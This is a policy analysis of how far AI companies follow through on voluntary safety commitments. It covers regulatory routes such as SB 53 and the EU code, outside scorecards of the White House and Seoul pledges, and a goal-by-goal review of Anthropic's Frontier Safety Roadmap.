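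xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the research, and both removed some details that outsiders could have checked. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, xAI had dropped the testing commitment and said that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that took part in its decisions. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" and changed a promise that the company's written safety arguments "will be updated" to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The companies' practices may not have changed, but neither company gave a clear reason for the edits, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or were weakening their commitments.

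### Where each element appears

| Document | Named owner | Target date | Completion criterion | Public tracking | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Starts "immediately", no end date | None for most promises | Reports on models, not on promises | Outsiders test models; no auditor for the promises |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies assign roles themselves | February 2025, for the framework only | A published framework | Openness about implementation, with exceptions | Companies explain outsiders' role, "if at all" |
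| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Company leaders sign; a board committee oversees | None | None; controls must be "robust" | None; reports go to the board | An independent auditor, not named |
| The same, with the dates of December 2026 | No change | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Team formed, auditor hired, standards in place | A roadmap, announced once | Date for hiring, none for finishing |
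| Paris Call, November 2026 | None reported | None | No common risk limits | None reported | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Twelve company frameworks | Clear at Microsoft, partial at Anthropic and NVIDIA | Mostly intervals for repeated tests | Clearest for security | Reports on models; Anthropic's separate roadmap is an exception | Regular compliance reviews at G42 and Anthropic |

No row has all five elements. The Seoul promise to publish a framework works without an owner or an auditor because anyone can see whether the framework was published. Few other safety tasks leave such visible proof. To check work done inside a company, such as a test or a security upgrade, readers depend on the measures in the last two columns, where the entries are weak.

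### When a company's own words become a duty

A government can make a company's voluntary safety framework binding while leaving the company to write it. California's SB 53 does this for developers that train the biggest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its own framework. Critics have already alleged one breach. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

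The law lists topics that the framework has to cover, including the use of third parties to assess risks and the internal arrangements for making sure that staff carry the framework out. But the strength of each duty depends on what the developer chose to write. A developer that writes "An outside firm will test every new model" takes on an obligation, while one that writes "We may invite outside firms to test our models" takes on almost none. This gives companies an incentive to word their commitments loosely. xAI made its changes before California enacted the law, so they can't confidently be attributed to this incentive, but the incentive applies to every later revision.

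A developer can also avoid keeping a promise by rewriting it. SB 53 at least requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, which would have answered the researchers' complaint about unexplained edits. The penalty is a weaker part of the law, because $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company covered. If a violation is discovered, the company's main loss will therefore come from bad publicity.

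The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out what a framework has to contain. Signing is voluntary, but the duties under the EU's AI Act apply either way, and following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it meets them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to dividing responsibility for severe risks into four parts: overseeing how the company manages the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

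The code includes a model for assigning these responsibilities. A board committee oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates, and assign narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how those risks are managed and must not also run the business activities that create them. A head of audit or similar figure provides assurance that the risk management is adequate. Signatories must also give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

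The code comes closest of these texts to requiring named owners, but it assigns them risks rather than tasks. An executive who owns "cyber risk" can still have many unfinished tasks with no deadlines. Signatories may also change who fills each role to suit their own structure.

A third legal route may exist for the September accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that public promises could allow the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act against companies that break them. Nobody has yet tested this route on the accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump left the commission out when listing agencies that could deal with bad actors. The accord's wording would also be an obstacle, because the commission would need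 a definition of "robust" before it could show that a company broke its promise of "robust" controls. The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would supply that definition. It also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, a question the accord leaves open.

### Flexible wording or checkable wording

Supporters of loose wording have a reasonable case. AI changes quickly, and the National Law Review argues that a rulebook prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. The Cato Institute supports the accord for the same reason, and approves of letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. Some safeguards don't exist yet, and no company can honestly promise that by next June it will have a proven way to control a model that resists control, because nobody knows whether the research will succeed. A company held to an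 outdated test may also focus on passing it instead of looking for new dangers.

Insisting on detailed promises may also mean that fewer companies sign, because such promises expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment. A loose promise from six leading developers could be worth more than a strict one from the two most careful. The accord offers some support for this, since the six companies that signed an undated text in September accepted dates in December. But loose wording doesn't guarantee signatures. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, even though it demanded little.

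The case against loose wording is that it makes failure impossible to detect. In the team model, public tracking helped by raising the chance that someone notices unfinished work. But if a company commits only to what it "may" do, an outsider who sees everything it does still can't find a broken promise. An auditor has the same difficulty, since a company that promised to "consider" outside testing can pass by showing minutes of a meeting where it discussed the idea.

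These arguments mostly concern different parts of a promise, so they conflict less than they seem to. Rapid change in AI is a good reason to leave the choice of test or safeguard open, but a company should still state who is responsible, when it will make the next decision and where it will publish the result. A new model doesn't make those details out of date, and if the person leaves or the date moves, the company can change the entry and explain why.

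The scores for the twelve frameworks suggest that scientific uncertainty is not the main reason for their vagueness. If it were, companies would be precise about ordinary management and vaguest where the science is least settled. The best existing practice does follow that pattern, scoring 75% for governance and 39% for analysing risks. But the median scores are 20% and 17%, so most frameworks are about as weak on who is responsible as on how to measure danger. The researchers suggest that the governance gap may exist because companies haven't adopted established practices, since banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for years. Methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI, however, may still need to be invented.

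The concern that detail will discourage companies from signing is harder to dismiss, and it may explain why the December deadlines are for hiring an auditor rather than finishing an audit. To avoid this, companies could sign a less detailed text first, with a date by which each must publish its own list of action items. The roadmaps due on 31 December 2026 could serve as those lists if they include owners and completion criteria.

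## Outside scorecards of what AI companies did

Outside researchers have tried to find out how much of their pledges AI companies have carried out, usually by using scorecards. The researchers split a pledge into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and search public documents for the answers. A company gets a point for each yes and zero for any question the search leaves unanswered.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, making 480 questions across the 16 companies. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

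### One indicator, from pledge to score

The third commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. As part of this, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. They said it would match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues reduced this promise to one criterion, whether the company runs such a programme for its models or AI services.

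The team first read each company's reports, policies and technical documents. Then they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search service, asking what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and checked the documents it linked to. Two researchers separately gave a score of 0 or 1, with a source and a quotation for each score. Where they disagreed, the whole team discussed the score.

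Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to earn the point with evidence. Its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. Salesforce got zero because, although it sells insider threat detection to its customers, the researchers found no clear sign that it protects its own AI systems in the same way. They found no evidence for OpenAI.

The criterion is much weaker than the promise. It leaves out "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, probably because public documents would rarely show whether a company met either standard. Anthropic's point therefore shows only that the company says it has a programme, not whether the programme would detect a theft.

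### Results for the White House commitments

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53% in the results section of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues, but 54% in its abstract.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% |
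| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this measure, which differ only in how they score Palantir, a data company that, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models. The lower average counts Palantir as a zero, and the higher one, 23%, gives it all three points by default.

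The same kind of default inflates the top row. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label, and the researchers gave them full marks. Those 32 automatic points are an eighth of all points awarded. Without them, the overall average falls from 53% to 50% (224 ÷ 448).

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, which makes the chatbot Pi, offers slight support for this explanation. It signed in July but scored 37%, below the September average.

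The other six July signatories took the top six places, and they were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership earned points because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shares information on risks. But membership affected at most two of the 30 indicators, or about 7 percentage points, and the members led the other companies by 34 points.

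### The Seoul deadline

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework had a deadline, 10 February 2025. Comparing the two is therefore a rough test of whether a deadline helps companies follow through.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced its results nine days after the deadline. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B−. Some of the ten had published something, including Meta and xAI, which both appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published a framework. But a framework also had to define the level of risk that would be intolerable, as the UK's AI Security Institute explained, and a company could publish a document that failed to do so.

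METR's list has no publication dates, so it can't show exactly which companies were on time. But one version must date from between February and August 2025, because xAI's framework was still a draft. A later version includes NVIDIA, and METR named the same twelve publishers in December 2025.

| | 16 original signatories | 4 that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published by early or mid-2025 | 10, counting xAI's draft | 1 (Magic) |
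| Published by December 2025 | 10 | 2 (Magic, NVIDIA) |
| Published a related document only | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Published nothing, in the later list | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

So at most ten of the original 16 signatories met the deadline, and at least six did if the Midas Project's count is right. Later signatories had less time. The UK government added further signatories to its page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), only on 7 February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

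Among the original signatories, xAI finished its draft, but no company without a framework published one between METR's two versions. The procrastination model predicts this when missing a deadline has no consequences, because once the deadline has passed, a company has no reason to act this month rather than next. The result would also fit companies that never meant to publish.

The ten companies that published frameworks are weaker evidence that the deadline worked. Anthropic had a framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can't explain it. Companies that published also tended to do better on the White House commitments, which nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had also signed. The seven of those nine that published a framework had averaged 70% on the White House scorecard, while IBM and Inflection, which did not publish one, had scored 53% and 37%. Greater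 resources or more interest in safety could explain both the higher scores and the published frameworks. The deadline is more likely to have influenced xAI, which released a draft in the month its framework was due.

The date did make failure easy to see, so the Midas Project could grade the companies within days. Wang and colleagues had to make 480 judgements about undated promises, and readers can still dispute many of them.

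### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its index comes out twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth and most recent. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources, including journalism, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the American scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

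The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
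| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not covered | F | 0.33 |

One sentence in the Summer 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+, but the company's score is just under the 2.3 required for that grade. Four companies' grades fell and one company's rose, though their conduct may not be the only reason. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military uses of AI, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

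The finding most relevant to follow-through is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

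If a company withdraws a difficult promise before anyone checks it, a one-time scorecard can easily miss the change, because a researcher working from the current text finds nothing broken. Repeated editions reveal the withdrawal, although the grades may not reflect it. Anthropic still got the highest grade of the nine for its safety framework, a B−, because the experts judged the quality of the whole framework, not just whether the company had kept its word.

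The index also measures things that no company promised, such as who has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of releasing open models that anyone can download and modify. That may be fair for some indicators, since a company has little control over a model running on other people's computers. But it doesn't excuse Mistral for not publishing the framework it agreed at Seoul to publish.

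### Secrecy or inaction

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can keep a promise without saying so publicly. They note that only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so a company that discloses nothing fails that one. For the other seven, they argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the commitments publicly and say they support transparency, and because one stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust.

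That argument is most open to dispute on security, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible. This is convincing for an indicator as undemanding as the one on insider threats, because saying that a programme exists gives away very little. Wang and colleagues recorded a zero when a company disclosed nothing, whereas the Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it.

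One way to find out whether a company has done nothing or has acted without disclosing it is to ask. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories asking what they had done on each commitment. Amazon (2025) sent a general statement that described how it encrypts customers' data and tests its models, but did not mention model weights or insider threats. Google went through the commitments in order. Under the heading on weights and insider threats, it described its security framework, its central security teams and an industry coalition it had helped to start, but did not describe a programme for detecting insiders. Under information sharing, it listed its signing of the Seoul pledge, a further commitment, as evidence that it had kept the earlier one.

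With these replies, inaction seems slightly more likely than it did from the public record alone, because each company was asked directly and had at least a month to answer. But the staff who handle such letters may not know about an insider programme or may not be allowed to discuss it.

Specific questions work better because a company's answer can confirm that a policy doesn't exist. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. But getting companies to take part is difficult, and only five of the nine returned the survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard that asks companies to report on themselves, also had less engagement in 2025 than the year before, and its researchers had to gather the evidence for six companies. Anthropic was one of the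 six, so failing to take part doesn't necessarily mean that a company has little to show.

Scorecards also give companies little reason to be candid. A company that admits it has no policy gets the same zero as one that stays silent, but it also gets a bad headline and can no longer hint that it is working on one in private.

### Points for very little

Scorecards can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute's experts found a similar mismatch in Meta's treatment of whistleblowers. They judged the written policy reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped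 someone from criticising it.

The institute's index has an entry for whether companies have put their safety frameworks into practice. It lists Anthropic's as "substantially implemented", with most of its safeguards in operation, but this comes from Anthropic's own survey answer. The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. Independent checks could fill that gap, but the experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Companies pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI indicated that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

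Researchers can also read the same document differently. In the White House study, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 questions, or 76%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but it is only about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if both scorers had answered yes at random 53% of the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The team settled the other 117 scores, 24% of the total, by discussion, so a much stricter or more lenient team could have reached a noticeably different average from the same documents.

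Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledge. A promise to "protect children" could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots, and the White House text sets no minimum for either. Wang and colleagues published every score with its justification, so readers can challenge individual decisions. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, which hides how much the experts disagreed.

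These problems affect the percentages more than the comparisons between companies. Wide gaps, such as the one between OpenAI and Apple, would probably remain if a different team did the scoring. The 53% average is much less reliable, and it doesn't show that the companies did half of what they promised.

### No comparison without the pledge

Even an accurate scorecard can't show whether a pledge changed anything, because it has no comparison group. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies want customers to know. The companies would almost certainly have described their models' abilities without a pledge.

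Some of the credited work was also older than the commitments. The search went back to the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. The source cited for Salesforce's point for protecting children is from 2019.

A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to similar companies that never signed, and to the signatories as they were before July 2023. If signatories improved more than the others, the pledge would be a plausible cause but not a certain one, because companies that choose to sign may already be planning to improve.

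Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. With such a page, outsiders don't have to search hundreds of documents and guess which ones a company would count. But the company chooses which actions to list, and the researchers say the page does not show whether Anthropic meets their standard.

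## A company's own log of dated safety goals: Anthropic's roadmap

Since February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of its safety goals with target dates and recorded what became of each one. Unlike the scorecards, this "Frontier Safety Roadmap" gives outsiders a list of tasks that the company itself planned to finish by a stated day. Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same revision that removed its best-known safety promise.

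### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, omits the promise.

The pledge was always weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. From the policy's second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards.

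Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, though it adds that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had moved slowly, that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and that it could not tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Williams and Freund add that a company that has to pause at a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it.

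Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards and to delay development when it has a clear lead over its rivals or when it needs to catch up with rivals that all have strong safety measures. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The policy did not require this delay, and nobody outside the company could have used it to predict the delay.

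Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first. They argue that breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release will not. On balance they came to favour the change, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides what counts as a good argument.

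The disagreement depends partly on what Anthropic would have done under the old pledge. The public lost little if Anthropic would have used the escape clause anyway, but lost something real if fear of embarrassment would have made it wait. We can't tell from its record which it would have done, because it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be hardest to build.

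### Publicity as a "forcing function"

The roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy. Anthropic describes its contents as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade itself against them. Many of the goals require several departments to cooperate, sometimes against the company's commercial interests. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function", or pressure to do work that people would otherwise put off.

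In the team model, publicity raises p, the chance that someone notices unfinished work. As evidence that this helps, Anthropic cites its experience with ASL-3, a set of protections against model theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop these protections, which it activated in May 2025. But the old policy made safeguards a condition of launching certain models, so late work could delay a product. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay anything, so L, the loss from being caught, is probably much smaller. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap goals. That would help in a different way, by reducing the burden of the work on each team.

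### The goals one by one

Anthropic keeps the log on its roadmap page (Anthropic, 2026). *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has closed or significantly changed. The table shows the status of the goals on 5 December 2026 and lists the two "moonshot" security projects as separate goals.

| Goal | First date | New date | Outcome | Who judged it |
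|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two started by 2 April | Anthropic |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal | Anthropic |
| Moonshot: first phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved"; physical security not a focus | Anthropic |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Finished, with a framework dated June | Anthropic, though anyone can read it |
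| Moonshot: prototype for tracing outputs to a model | 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" in full | Anthropic |
| Alignment measures | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired 19 October | Anthropic |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
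| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Security improvements "across the board" | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; two areas added in October | Nobody yet |

The data-retention goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic promises not to keep, a promise that makes misuse harder to detect. The goal's summary said the company would write a report and set new goals based on it, but the detailed terms let Anthropic announce within six weeks that it would set none. It did so on 5 May, explaining that it had begun a major project on data retention and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Anthropic therefore met the detailed terms, but the work that would reduce the risk now has no public date.

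The mock research environment was meant to show how Anthropic's work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The first phase required only an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory, built prototype environments and started using some controls, but had not focused on physical security. Physical controls belonged to the wider project, so that alone doesn't mean the first phase failed. The October entry also mentions tests of lost productivity and work on the systems that would take longest to change, but no completed analysis of costs and timelines, so it is unclear whether Anthropic finished one. The archive nevertheless marks the goal "Completed", without the word "broadly".

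For the other moonshot project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", saying the old name implied too narrow an approach. The new name could also describe a weaker method, so outsiders can't tell from the roadmap entry how strong the proof is.

Automated red-teaming has the best-documented result. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it aimed to develop an internal method at least as good as all of those people combined. Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of filters, 24 comparisons in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

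The result is impressive, but the test was narrower than the goal. It covered only filters for biological weapons, and it compared the system with the best single entry on each question, although a crowd might find ten different weaknesses where the best entrant finds one. Anthropic had set the criterion that its own findings be more substantial overall, and it judged that they were. It plans to publish more detail.

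The policy roadmap is the only finished goal whose main product outsiders can read. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published to meet it would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with power to act. The framework's June date suggests that Anthropic met the 1 July deadline, although it did not log the goal as finished until 8 July. It then took until 19 October to set the new policy goals.

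The first of those, the proposal on embedded evaluators, is due on 15 December 2026. No separate proposal had appeared by 5 December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering both embedded evaluators and the pace of development, so it overlaps with both open policy goals. If Anthropic later counts the essay towards the December goal, readers can check whether it answers the questions the company set itself: how governments should support evaluators' access, who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The January goal is easier to meet, because Anthropic can either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to.

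### What changed on the page

Stored copies of the roadmap from 7 June and 24 November 2026 show no unlogged change to the date or summary of any goal open in both. The only wrong date is in the June copy, where Anthropic (2026) gave 15 September for the first moonshot phase although its log gave 30 September. Anthropic logged a correction on 29 July and called the error a typo, which is believable because the log entry from May already had the later date. Comparing two copies can't reveal a change made and reversed between them, and the archive doesn't include the February wording of the goals still open.

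Anthropic left some of the page's text out of date. In November, a month after retiring the alignment goal, it still listed "systematic alignment audits" among the things it expected to have in place by the time AI could automate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also includes systematic alignment assessments in its plans for that stage. Anthropic therefore still appears to plan the assessments, but without a date.

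Anthropic also updates the log in batches. The 12 entries are dated across six days, and five of them are from 19 October. The alignment goal was due on 1 October, so for 18 days readers could not tell from the page whether Anthropic had met, missed or abandoned it.

### One log, several completion rates

By 5 December Anthropic had closed seven of the 12 goals. The completion rate depends on how one counts the retired goal and the late one, and on whose judgement one accepts.

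| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's verdicts, leaving out the retired goal | 6 ÷ 6 | 100% |
| Anthropic's verdicts on all closed goals | 6 ÷ 7 | 86% |
| Finished by the first date set | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% |
| Finished, with the main product open to public inspection | 1 ÷ 7 | 14% |

The third row counts the moonshot launch as on time, although it was due on 1 April and Anthropic reported it as finished "by April 2nd". If it was a day late, the rate falls to 57%. All four rows include red-teaming, which wasn't due until January, but leave out the other goals with later dates. This favours the company, because it counts a goal met early but not the goals that could still be missed. Of the six goals that had fallen due, Anthropic finished five according to its own assessment (83%) and four by the first date (67%).

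The 86% fairly summarizes Anthropic's own account, as long as readers know the company graded itself. The 14% does not mean that the other work is missing, since much security work has to stay confidential. With only seven closed goals, changing one verdict moves the rate by 14 percentage points. The rates also count starting a project the same as finishing a difficult one, and the five open goals include some of the largest projects.

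Like the scorecards, the log has no comparison group, such as similar internal projects that Anthropic never announced, so even meeting every goal wouldn't show that publicity had helped. The completion dates offer slight evidence that deadlines concentrate effort. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days before its deadline and lists both moonshot projects as completed on the day they were due. But it finished red-teaming almost three months early, and the archive may use the target date as the completion date for the moonshot work.

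### Who owns the goals and who checks them

The roadmap does not name an owner for any goal. Version 3.4 of the policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the policy, including making sure the work has enough resources. Since the policy requires Anthropic to maintain the roadmap, the officer is most clearly answerable for it. The policy does not name the officer, but AI Productivity reported in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was taking over the post. Having one officer for the whole policy is better than having none, but the roadmap's goals range from building security to lobbying, so someone else must be running each of them.

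Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap, which the public cannot see, with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the board. An employee who knows that a goal is slipping can therefore compare the work with the full text. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, though missing a goal is not in itself a breach unless the miss goes unreported.

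Outside checks mostly cover Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and are published every three to six months. These reports must cover changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, so a reviewer of a whole report would see Anthropic's account of them. But under the policy, reviewers judge the report's reasoning and openness and do not have to inspect the work behind each goal. Outside review is required only if the models are capable enough to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust requests it. The yearly compliance review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that Anthropic posted its updates but not that they were accurate.

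METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section of the February Risk Report, not the roadmap. It shows why an outside reader is useful. According to METR, a staff survey that Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Nobody has published a comparable criticism of the roadmap's verdicts.

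METR may now be able to write one. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on its practices. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, does need approval to publish. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, which limits their independence, but METR's access would be enough to check at least some of the closed goals.

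The August report also shows the risk of relying on self-assessment. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said it now considered other, similar problems more likely. It deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but a company that can overlook a missing safeguard on that scale can also, in good faith, mark a roadmap goal as finished when it isn't.

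### Justified revisions and lowered goals

Anthropic reserves the right to change its goals but says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. This standard is sensible, but outsiders can rarely see the real reason for a change. They can look at what the company learned, what it did with the time it saved and whether the record still counts the original goal.

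The delay to the first moonshot phase does fairly well on this test. Anthropic announced it ten days before the deadline, set a new date and kept the old one in the log. It said it was moving staff and money to its broader security improvements, where they would do more good, and that it doubted isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. Those are legitimate reasons, but the date for the broader goal stayed at 1 July 2027, and the log doesn't show how much progress the extra resources produced. An entry listing the improvements finished early would have made the decision much easier to judge.

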